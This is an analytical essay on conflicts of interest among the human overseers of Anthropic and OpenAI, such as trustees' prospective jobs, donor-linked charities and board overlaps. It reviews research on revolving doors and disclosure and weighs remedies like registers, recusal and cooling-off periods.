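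This example uses an imaginary trustee and invented figures. She earns $100,000 a year as a trustee. A senior job at the company would pay her $2 million a year in salary and stock, and she would expect to keep it for four years, earning $8 million in total. Without it, she would earn $400,000 a year elsewhere, or $1.6 million over the same period. The company's job is therefore worth an extra $6.4 million to her.

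Suppose an overseer thinks she has a 5% chance of a job offer from the company. She is considering a candidate whom management dislikes for an empty seat on the company's board, and she thinks leading the campaign for that candidate would reduce her chance of an offer to 2%. Multiplying that three-point drop by the job's extra value of $6.4 million gives an expected loss of $192,000. That is nearly twice her annual fee, even though she will probably never work for the company.

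Her incentive depends on how much opposing management would lower her chance of an offer. If she had a 50% chance whatever she did, opposing management would cost her nothing. The table shows how the $192,000 changes under different assumptions.

| Invented case | Extra value of the job | Chance of an offer if she goes along | Chance if she opposes management | Expected effect of opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
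| No talks yet | $6.4 million | 5% | 2% | Loses $192,000 |
| She has a nearly equal offer elsewhere | $400,000 | 5% | 2% | Loses $12,000 |
| Talks are under way | $6.4 million | 60% | 20% | Loses $2.56 million |
| The company prefers people who stand up to it | $6.4 million | 5% | 6% | Gains $64,000 |

Once talks begin, the overseer's incentive to avoid an argument is more than thirteen times as large, because a single argument can now lose her a job she is likely to get. This is the main reason it matters when Cuéllar's talks started. The federal ethics statute's restrictions begin at roughly the same point.

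The small incentive in the first row lasts longer, though, and it applies to every trustee who would consider working for the company. Of the nine people who have served on the Trust, one has taken a job at Anthropic. That is far too few to estimate a probability from, but it does show the remaining trustees that such a job is possible. (Holden Karnofsky's later job at Anthropic doesn't add to the count, because the company he had overseen was OpenAI.)

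The calculation also leaves out motives other than money. Cuéllar explained his decision by saying that "there is no more consequential place to be shaping that work right now". Someone who believes this might want the job even at an academic salary. A trustee who wants influence inside the company could be reluctant to annoy its leaders, and a perfect ban on financial interests would not remove that motive.

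### Fidji Simo and OpenAI

OpenAI had already hired one of its own overseers. Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in March 2024, which gave her a vote on whether to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that she would run its applications business, which includes ChatGPT, and report to Altman. She started that August.

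Simo, who later went to work for Altman, therefore had more direct power over him as an OpenAI director than Cuéllar ever had over Daniela Amodei, since Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss an executive themselves. But Simo had a smaller share of her board's power than Cuéllar had of the trustees' power. OpenAI's board had about ten members in early 2025, and its other outside directors could easily have outvoted her.

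OpenAI announced her new job in the same week that it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, which the directors had been considering for months. A director who expected to join management, presumably with equity, had a personal reason to care how much power and money the company's investors would get. Someone suspicious of her motives would not have predicted the board's decision to leave the nonprofit in control. There is no public account of when she and Altman began to discuss the job, or of any votes from which she recused herself.

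OpenAI's no-equity rule could not have dealt with the prospect of a job at the company, because a director could count as independent the day before she accepted an executive post with a large stock award.

Simo was in a stronger position than the hypothetical trustee because she already ran a listed company, Instacart, and could have stayed there if Altman had decided not to hire her. Her pay at OpenAI isn't public, so it's unknown how much more the new job is worth to her.

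### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

An overseer's next job can create a conflict even when the company isn't the employer. Paul Christiano left the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models. If he had stayed on the Trust, he would have been examining Anthropic's models for the government while choosing the company's directors.

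Before he left, the hope of this job gave him no obvious reason to be lenient. Anthropic's managers couldn't give it to him, it came with a federal salary and no stock, and an institute that tests models would be unlikely to want someone lenient. If the prospect influenced him, it probably encouraged him to be strict. Press reports had named him as the likely choice by early March, more than a month before the government confirmed it, so other people at Anthropic could ask whether he should step back in the meantime.

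The greater risk came after Christiano moved to the institute, because he might have been too lenient with a company he had recently served as a trustee. Under federal rules, an official is generally expected to stay out of specific matters involving an organisation where he was a trustee within the past year if a reasonable person would question his impartiality, unless his agency authorises him to take part. A lawyer could argue that the rule did not apply because Christiano had served the Trust and not Anthropic. That August, well within the year, the institute signed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its new models. It is not public whether Christiano had any part in it.

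A trustee who went into government was subject to a rule about his old ties for a year. Anthropic has announced no similar restriction on Cuéllar, who moved to the company itself.

### The case for hiring overseers

The usual defence of such moves is that few people are qualified. Someone who understands AI, knows how governments work and has the trust of both political parties is valuable to a company and to the body that oversees it. A ban on hiring overseers might put off good candidates for the Trust, especially mid-career people who can't rule out working in the industry later.

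The scarcity of such people is also a reason to leave them where they are. Cuéllar's exit left the Trust with three members for eleven weeks, until Christopher Stubbs joined. This gap fell in the last months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The company can't simply dismiss a trustee who causes trouble, but it can offer them a better job. There is no sign that Anthropic hired Cuéllar to remove him from the Trust.

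A better argument is that people with good alternatives have less to fear. Cuéllar had a Stanford professorship and two directorships, so he could have offended everyone at Anthropic without risking his livelihood. But good alternatives protect an overseer from threats more than from the temptation of a job at the company. In the invented example, another offer of nearly equal value reduced the trustee's incentive, and few universities can match the stock awards of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

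Companies may also want to hire the overseers who stood up to them. An executive who has to win governments' trust is more useful if people believe he thinks for himself. Researchers have tested a version of this idea on regulators who join the industries they supervised. It probably applies less to Anthropic's trustees, because a regulator's fines and lawsuits are public, while the trustees argue and vote in private. Outsiders wouldn't know that a trustee had been tough on the company, but management might.

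Finally, an independent-minded overseer may do more good inside the company. Cuéllar's study helped to produce a law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and incidents, and as an executive he can influence which laws Anthropic supports every week, while a trustee chooses a director only occasionally. But Daniela Amodei had no power to dismiss him when he was on the Trust, and he now works for her while giving any advice.

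## Is there evidence that indirect ties change overseers' decisions?

The research on indirect ties comes from company boards, government agencies and credit-rating firms, not from AI companies. Company directors tend to be more generous to a chief executive if the company gives to their charities or if they share the chief executive's background. The prospect of a job makes some officials more lenient and others stricter.

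Influence is hard to distinguish from agreement in all of this research. If a charity's president votes with management after a large gift, the gift may have swayed her, or the company may have chosen a charity whose president already agreed with it. The better studies examine cases where something changes the tie without changing the overseer's opinions.

### Gifts to directors' charities

Cai, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Paying by Donating*, studied companies that gave to charities linked to their independent directors. Chief executives at these companies earned 9.4% more on average than those at companies that made no such gifts.

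An early draft, *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* (2016), covers S&P 500 companies from 2003 to 2012. When a company donated to a director's charities, the donations averaged about $500,000, two and a half times the director's annual pay. In 2008 alone, the energy company Exelon donated to seven charities linked to the chair of its compensation committee. Exelon told shareholders that the donations were immaterial under its independence criteria.

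The extra pay appeared only where the gifts went to charities linked to members of the compensation committee, which sets the chief executive's pay. When the gifts went to the committee chair's charities, the difference rose to 15.6%. In the draft, financial reporting was also worse only at companies that gave to charities linked to the audit committee's chair or to several of its members. A company that was simply careless with money would probably overpay its chief executive no matter which directors' charities it supported.

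Companies typically started these gifts after the director joined the board and stopped after the director left. But pay and gifts could still have risen together for some unrelated reason, so Cai and colleagues looked at cases where universities fired their football or basketball coaches. Replacing a coach can cost millions of dollars, usually when alumni are giving less than expected. A director with ties to the university then faces pressure to raise money, and the company tends to help. A team's losing season has no bearing on what the company's chief executive deserves, but the chief executive's pay still rose with the gifts that the firings predicted.

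This is good evidence that the gifts themselves affected pay, but it comes from directors with ties to universities, who may not be typical. The evidence on firing is weaker. Chief executives seemed less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance if the company gave to charities linked to many of its directors, but this finding is only "suggestive", according to the paper's abstract.

Ofer (2025), in *Granting Favors*, criticised the study for ignoring when directors were affiliated with charities. The study may therefore have counted some gifts made before a director joined a charity or after they left. Random errors of this kind would normally make the measured effect too small.

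Ofer examined when companies began giving to directors' nonprofits, using 300 S&P 500 companies from 2014 to 2019. Half of the companies gave to a director's nonprofit at least once, and in about half of those cases the giving began only after the director had ties to both organizations. Ofer also searched the websites and annual reports of nonprofits linked to directors of 50 companies, and found that 68% of the companies had made such gifts that did not appear in their foundations' public filings. These figures show that the gifts are common and easy to miss, but they do not show that the directors became worse overseers.

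### Gifts to nonprofits that advise regulators

Many of Anthropic's trustees have run nonprofits, so it also matters whether money changes what a nonprofit says in public. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tested this with the comments organisations send to US federal agencies about proposed rules, using data on 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits from 2003 to 2016.

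The study compared each pair of a company and a nonprofit with the same pair in other years, so a lasting similarity in outlook could not explain the results. In an average year, the chance that a pair commented on the same rule was 0.175%. It was 76% higher, about 0.31%, when the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. In the strictest comparison, the increase was 46%. Donations made the year after the comments showed no such association.

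The nonprofit's comments also became slightly more similar to the donor's, by 6.1% of a standard deviation, which would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. That estimate is statistically weak. Money seems to have a larger effect on whether a nonprofit comments at all.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or companies may be funding nonprofits that already agree with them when their support is useful. For example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing. The next year, both objected to parts of a proposed mortgage rule that they thought would keep people from getting loans. The bank had a commercial reason to object, but Greenlining could easily have opposed the rule's 20% down payment without the bank's money.

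Even if the second explanation is correct, there is still a problem if a regulator doesn't know about the donation and takes the nonprofit's comment for an independent opinion. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were closer to a company's comments when a nonprofit the company had recently funded also commented.

The study could not trace executives' personal gifts or gifts that companies made directly rather than through a foundation. Donations from Anthropic's founders, or from a company subsidiary such as its Public Benefit Fund, would fall into these categories.

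### Friends and former employers

Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim published an influential study of social ties on boards in 2009, using Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two of the following: university, military service, home region, academic discipline and industry. Sharing one was enough if they also had a close connection to the same third person.

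Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards had an independent majority by the usual financial and family tests, but only 62% did when they also excluded socially tied directors. Boards that passed the usual tests did not pay their chief executives significantly less than boards that failed them. But boards that also passed the social test paid about $3.3 million a year less, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. Among boards that passed the usual tests, those that failed the social test paid significantly more.

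The main weakness is that Hwang and Kim inferred friendship from biographies. Two people from the same university may never have met or may dislike each other. Chief executives can also influence who joins the board, so a powerful one may get both friendly directors and high pay without the friendships causing the pay. Hwang and Kim did find that the extra pay predicted worse results, which it shouldn't if these were just complicated companies that needed an expensive chief executive and a board that works closely with her.

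The draft by Cai and colleagues also suggests that the usual definition of independence leaves out ties that matter. Earlier research had disagreed about whether independent boards pay chief executives less. When Cai and colleagues no longer counted directors as independent if their charities received company money, boards with more independent directors did pay less.

A tie to a former employer can also affect decisions after the job ends. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a 2026 study of SEC accountants who used to work for large accounting firms. Someone who came from Deloitte, for example, was less likely to find an error in a company's accounts if Deloitte had audited them. The accountants had no financial stake in the outcome, and the bias faded over several years.

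Loyalty might explain this, but so might training, since an accountant who learned Deloitte's methods could overlook the same mistakes as Deloitte's auditors. Either way, a trustee who used to work for an Anthropic investor's philanthropy could overlook the same problems as its staff long after leaving.

### Why a future job can push either way

Economists have found evidence that hoping for a job in industry can make officials either more lenient or stricter. An official might go easy on possible employers so that they like her. But if employers want skilled people, she can also impress them by being good at her current job, which may mean being strict.

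Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found some of the clearest evidence of leniency toward future employers. They linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them.

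An examiner could simply think highly of one firm's work, approve it often and later want to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several tests that make this explanation less likely:

- The examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, where they might have wanted to work.
- The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left for a firm favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
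- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so the examiners could not have picked the easy ones. The main limit on applying the results elsewhere is that junior examiners make many decisions that few people notice and their supervisors barely check.

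Credit analysts have a similar conflict because they rate securities for companies that might hire them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and found that analysts gave inflated ratings to firms they were about to join, but not to other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings. The comparison helps rule out that the firms were actually safer, though an analyst could still have sincerely believed they were.

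The hope of a job at a prestigious investment bank, however, apparently made credit rating analysts work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. Prestigious investment banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of comparable colleagues. Accuracy also improved by 38% to 44% when an analyst's chance of such a job rose by one standard deviation.

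But Kempf also found that an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank. ProMarket reports that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's. So an analyst can get better at the job overall and still favour one company.

The best evidence that indirect ties make overseers stricter comes from lawyers at the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government, and were more likely to have charged the company's chief executive. Damages were 28% higher in cases handled by lawyers who later joined a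 firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation than in cases handled by those who joined a mid-ranking firm.

deHaan and colleagues also found some evidence of weaker enforcement by lawyers based in Washington and by those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. They could not observe cases in which a lawyer decided not to bring charges, which would be the easiest favour to hide. They warn that their averages can't show whether any particular lawyer did a future employer a favour.

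A newer study, also of government lawyers, suggests the opposite. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, compared federal prosecutors who later entered private practice with those who stayed. The prosecutors who left had been more lenient towards companies, most clearly when a large law firm was involved in the case. But prosecutors who like to settle may be more likely to leave, and the data omit companies that prosecutors chose not to charge.

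Officials also seem to protect their job prospects long before they have an offer. Some federal restrictions on later employment apply only above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined payroll data on 23 million federal employees and found unusually many earning just below that salary, as if they had avoided a raise to keep their options open. Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*, reports an estimate that removing all the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3%, a small effect for such a large change in the rules.

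The results may conflict less than they appear to. The patent examiners and credit analysts were lenient towards the firms that later hired them. The SEC lawyers mostly joined opposing law firms rather than the companies they had charged, and a law firm gains from hiring someone its clients fear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise argues that the effect depends on the agency an official leaves and the role they take.

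An Anthropic trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic is in the examiners' position, because the company she oversees is also the possible employer.

### How well the studies fit AI companies

The ties examined in these studies resemble some of those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but none matches closely. In the study of directors' charities, the company made the gifts and its chief executive could influence them, whereas the founding Anthropic trustees' employers received money linked to the philanthropy of an investor who did not run Anthropic. The study's results would apply better to a future grant from the Public Benefit Fund to a trustee's employer, since Anthropic's board controls the fund.

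The decisions also differ. Neither the director who approves an extra $1 million for the chief executive nor anyone else may much notice the cost. The choice of a director for a leading AI company attracts attention, so a trustee has more reason to worry about her reputation. But researchers have no benchmark for how cautious an AI company's board should be, whereas they could compare a chief executive's pay with pay at hundreds of similar companies.

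The studies also needed far more decisions than the overseers of AI companies will ever make. Suppose overseers without a tie side with management 60% of the time, and a tie increases that by 15%, to 69%, which is about the size of the effect in the patent study. A standard test would need about 440 decisions by overseers with the tie and 440 by overseers without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The Trust has elected four known directors in about three years. At that rate, making 880 decisions would take more than 600 years.

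Even that many elections might not be enough. The patent study could compare how one examiner treated different firms, but a trustee oversees only Anthropic. Comparing trustees with one another doesn't help much, since all five founding trustees ran organisations funded by overlapping donors. The Trust also acts as a group and doesn't publish individual votes.

The research is still useful for judging the risk before anyone has made a decision. Its findings make it hard to argue that such ties are harmless just because the overseer owns no shares or the money goes to charity. But an average effect is weak evidence about any one person. If a tie changes one decision in ten, most people with the tie still decide as they would have without it.

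### What the public record can show

The Trust's choice of directors is the most direct public evidence of how its members use their power. It elected Jay Kreps in 2024 and later Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. All four had held senior jobs in business, and none is mainly known for AI safety. A critic could say the Trust prefers people management would be comfortable with, while a defender could reply that a company worth more than $1 trillion needs directors who have run large organisations.

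Other decisions by the two companies' overseers are just as open to interpretation.

| Public record | Explanation in which a tie mattered | Explanation in which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust elected four directors with business careers | Trustees avoided candidates who might annoy management | Trustees thought these were the best candidates |
| Kreps's seat was empty from May 2026 until at least 7 October | A trustee did not want an argument with the company | Three trustees needed time to find a good replacement |
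| Anthropic's trustees publicly opposed none of the company's major decisions | Trustees went easy on the company | They agreed with the decisions, or objected in private |
| OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 | Some directors wanted to help a competitor or a donor | The directors no longer trusted him |
| OpenAI's board kept the nonprofit in control in 2025 | Directors wanted to keep their own positions | Two attorneys general and many critics objected to the original plan |

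The Trust's appointments can tell us little about whether ties influence the trustees, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that ties influence them. She expects influenced trustees to choose a director whom management likes 70% of the time, and uninfluenced trustees to do so 60% of the time, because they often agree with management anyway. If management liked all four directors, her estimate should rise only to about 32%. If management opposed all four, it should fall to about 7%. In reality, outsiders don't know what management thought of any of the four.

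The names of rejected candidates would be better evidence than the names of those appointed. If the trustees passed over a well-qualified critic of the company, the reasons they gave each other at the time would be important evidence. The timing of an appointment is weak evidence, like the choice itself, because outsiders can't tell whether a delay happened because the trustees were reluctant or because their first choice declined.

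Decisions that go against an overseer's financial interest, such as Ilya Sutskever's vote to fire Altman, are more informative than decisions that serve it. Anthropic's trustees have made no comparable decision in public. If a trustee whose employer relied on Anthropic's money openly opposed a profitable launch, that would be good evidence that the money had not determined her decision. A vote for the launch would be weak evidence that it had, since she might have thought the model was safe.

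The best evidence would come from comparing a trustee's decisions before and after a tie began. Cai and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because tax records gave the year of each gift and company records gave the chief executive's pay. But the public does not know how Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the trustee who took a job at Anthropic, voted or when his talks about the job began.

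## Which rules would catch these ties, and what would they cost?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a tie changed a decision, so a useful rule must address the tie before the overseer decides. Six remedies could help do that for a trustee or nonprofit director. Anthropic's trust agreement may already contain some of them.

### Six remedies

A public register of interests would list each overseer's outside jobs, larger investments and relatives with a stake in the company, along with the main donors to the overseer's employer. Reporting amounts in bands would protect some privacy. When Holden Karnofsky declined to say how much equity his wife had, his critics could have learned most of what they wanted to know from a band such as "more than $10 million" or "less than $100,000". But a register alone would not restrict what overseers do.

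A rule on imputed interests would treat some other parties' holdings, including an employer's, as the overseer's own, as 18 U.S.C. § 208 does for federal officials. If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gave shares to Neil Buddy Shah's employer, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), either CHAI would have to sell them or Shah would have to leave the Trust. The rule would not cover cash gifts to CHAI from a donor who owns Anthropic stock, because the donor is not Shah's employer.

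Recusal works poorly when Anthropic's trustees elect directors, but they also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, and a trustee could easily sit out advice on the Public Benefit Fund. Published minutes would let outsiders check that the trustee had recused. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years, so Ben Bernanke worked under a much more demanding rule when he chaired the Fed. The Trust could publish recusals promptly and keep the names of rejected candidates private.

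A cooling-off period would delay a move like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's from the Trust to Anthropic's staff. The invented trustee stood to lose an expected $192,000 by opposing management. If the wait came out of her four years in the job, a one-year wait would cut that loss to $144,000 and a two-year wait to $96,000. The rule may affect the company more, since it usually wants to fill a post soon and would hire someone else. California law voids most contracts that keep people out of a job, so Anthropic might have to adopt the rule as its own hiring policy.

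Limits on gifts would bar the company, its founders and perhaps its large investors from funding an organisation that an overseer runs. The limits have to cover the founders, who could otherwise make the same gift with their own money. Nobody could realistically police the gifts of thousands of employees as well.

An outside body, such as a court, a state attorney general or a panel of universities, could appoint the overseers. Trustees who choose their own successors can easily keep choosing from one circle. Outside appointment would weaken management's influence but leave every financial tie in place, and the new appointer would have interests too. A government in a dispute with Anthropic, as the Pentagon was in 2026, could use its appointments to punish the company.

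| Remedy | Family | Employers and funders | Other investments | Future jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals once talks begin |
| Imputed interests | Closes for listed relatives | Closes for employers' holdings, not for their donors | Leaves open | Closes once talks begin |
| Recusal with published minutes | Partly closes | Partly closes | Partly closes | Partly closes once talks begin |
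| Cooling-off period | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Weakens |
| Limits on gifts | Leaves open | Closes for the donors it names | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Outside appointment | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

### Proposals for OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the public proposals concern OpenAI, because a charity controls it and state attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 a group of former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the company's restructuring, demand transparency and keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI told Fortune that its board intended to strengthen the nonprofit.

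EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, argued that if the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit overlap too much with the for-profit's leaders, outsiders can't tell whose interests they serve, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, partly met this objection. His October 2025 agreement with OpenAI required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety.

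OpenAI filled the new seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, with Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee. The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement but not its intent, since only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are now not on the company's board. The other is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The agreement lets that committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so the separation at least covers its chair. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

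Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, thought the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes her as saying of the directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Separate directors reduce that problem but don't remove it, because the Foundation they serve still owns about a quarter of the company.

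Since then, critics have mostly asked for investigation and disclosure. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras and to compel the company to hand over documents about alleged conflicts of interest. An inquiry confined to that contract would not cover Sam Altman's far larger interest in Helion. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition has also asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance guards well enough against conflicts.

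The Republican attorneys general who wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that month wanted assurances for investors about conflicts of interest and material relationships, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) similarly argued that the SEC must make sure investors understand the conflicts in OpenAI's structure. Meeting these requests would help investors price the shares, but it would not require any director to step aside.

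No public official has had the same leverage over Anthropic's Trust, which is not a charity seeking approval for a restructuring. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such large decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic's public answer to such doubts is its July 2026 description of the trustees as independent, which does not mention relatives, employers or later jobs.

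Any new rule would also have to last. If a supermajority of Anthropic's investors ended the Trust, any conflict rules would presumably end too. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure hindered a public offering, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. But a well-known experiment found that disclosure can make advice worse.

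Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. These estimators earned more for accurate guesses, and each received a suggested value from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more for high guesses learned of this conflict of interest.

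| How advisers earned more | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators became more sceptical, taking an average of $6.02 off the suggestion instead of $3.35, but the extra $2.67 was too little to offset the increase. They guessed higher and earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and his co-authors suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and some because they felt that a warning made it fair to exaggerate.

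Unlike these advisers, trustees vote. A member of the public who reads in a register that a trustee's charity depends on an Anthropic founder can't discount the trustee's vote. Managers could in principle discount a trustee's advice, but unlike the estimators, who wanted the truth, they may be happy to receive lenient advice. Whether voting or advising, a trustee could still feel that a warning makes bias fair.

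Later experiments have found conditions in which disclosure does less harm or some good. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that disclosure backfires when people don't discount the advice enough, and that seeing biased and unbiased advice side by side helps them discount it. A Trust whose members have different ties would allow a similar comparison, but a Trust drawn from one donor's circle would not.

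Who makes the disclosure also matters. In other experiments by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict or people could decide in private. A trustee's colleagues might react similarly if she told them about her brother's job herself, so it would be better for the Trust's lawyer to announce it and propose a recusal.

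Disclosure works best when advisers can avoid the conflict. In a later version of the coin experiment, advisers could turn down the arrangement that rewarded bad advice, and the disclosure requirement led many to do so. Deck and Tracy also used jars of coins in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Trustees don't compete for clients, though most have a reputation to lose.

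A register should therefore work reasonably well for ties that an overseer can drop. Someone who would be embarrassed to list $200,000 of Nvidia stock can sell it. But an overseer can't end a family tie, such as one to a brother, and a charity's chief executive can't easily replace a donor who pays for a third of its work. Those ties need recusal or a limit on the payment itself.

### What strict rules cost

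A rule barring people who ran organisations that received money from Open Philanthropy or GiveWell would have excluded all five of the Trust's first members. Anthropic would then have needed five people in 2023 who understood AI policy, safety or public benefit work and had no connection with one of the field's largest funders. Few such people existed, and some would have had ties to technology companies instead.

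People with tenure, savings or a pension pass a strict test most easily. Bernanke, a 72-year-old former Federal Reserve chair, can afford to turn down paid work. A 40-year-old researcher who depends on grants may not be able to, even if she knows more about how a model could deceive its evaluators.

Anthropic could widen the pool of candidates by paying trustees enough to live on. Five salaries of $500,000 would cost $2.5 million a year, less than half a percent of what the company spent matching employees' donations in 2025. A full salary would make losing the seat more painful, so each trustee should have a single fixed term that neither the company nor the other trustees could cut short without cause.

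Strict rules can also remove the overseers most likely to slow a company down. A ban on Coefficient Giving's money would exclude many AI safety researchers from the fifth seat on Anthropic's Trust. The Trust has had no such researcher since Christiano left, and he now helps OpenAI's Foundation. A permanent ban on joining a rival would have kept him from OpenAI, but a two-year ban would not have, because he had left the Trust 29 months earlier.

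### The current trustees under two rules

Two invented rules help show the effect of strictness. The lenient one bars trustees, their spouses and their minor children from holding Anthropic stock, and lists other ties in a public register. It requires a trustee's recusal only if Anthropic provides more than 5% of the revenue of an organisation the trustee runs.

The strict rule adds four requirements:

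- A trustee may not run an organisation that takes money from Anthropic, its founders or its large investors' philanthropies, even through an intermediary.
- A trustee may not do paid work for a firm that invests in Anthropic.
- An employer's Anthropic shares count as the trustee's own.
- A trustee may not join Anthropic's staff for two years after leaving the Trust.

The trustees' household investments are not public, so the table assumes that none of them breaks the lenient rule.

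| Trustee | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Disclose CHAI's grants from GiveWell | Resign from one post, unless CHAI gives up the money |
| Richard Fontaine | Disclose his think tank's donors | Resign from one post, unless the think tank gives up Open Philanthropy's money |
| Ben Bernanke | Disclose any current work for Citadel or PIMCO | Give up that work if he still does it and the firm invests in Anthropic |
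| Christopher Stubbs | Disclose his post at Harvard and his government advisory work | Resign from one post if Harvard's endowment owns Anthropic shares |

Based on the facts now public, nobody would have to recuse themselves under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, Shah and Fontaine would probably both leave the Trust. Its two remaining members, an economist and an astrophysicist, would then choose a majority of Anthropic's board.

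The strict rule might also force Stubbs out, because Harvard's endowment is worth more than $50 billion and could easily own some Anthropic stock, directly or through a fund. A professor of astrophysics has no say over those investments and would hardly be affected if they fell, so the rule would need an exception for employees who don't run the organisation or manage its money. Kahn also reported that Stubbs is a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Neither rule does much about that tie. If JASON studied Anthropic's models for the Pentagon, he ought to sit that study out, even though he would have no money at stake.

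The lenient rule is too weak for the ties that matter most. It would have let Cuéllar join Anthropic in August 2026, while the strict rule would have made him wait until August 2028. The lenient rule would also let the Public Benefit Fund give CHAI $10 million without a recusal, if that was less than 5% of the charity's revenue.

A better compromise would put most of the restrictions on Anthropic instead of the trustees. The company could promise that it, its founders and the fund will give nothing to an organisation that a trustee runs, and that it will not hire a trustee for a year or two after they leave. All four current trustees could stay, and a register would list their older ties. The drawback is that losing a grant would hurt the patients CHAI might have treated with it, rather than Shah. If the grant were large enough to matter, Shah could leave the Trust before CHAI applied.
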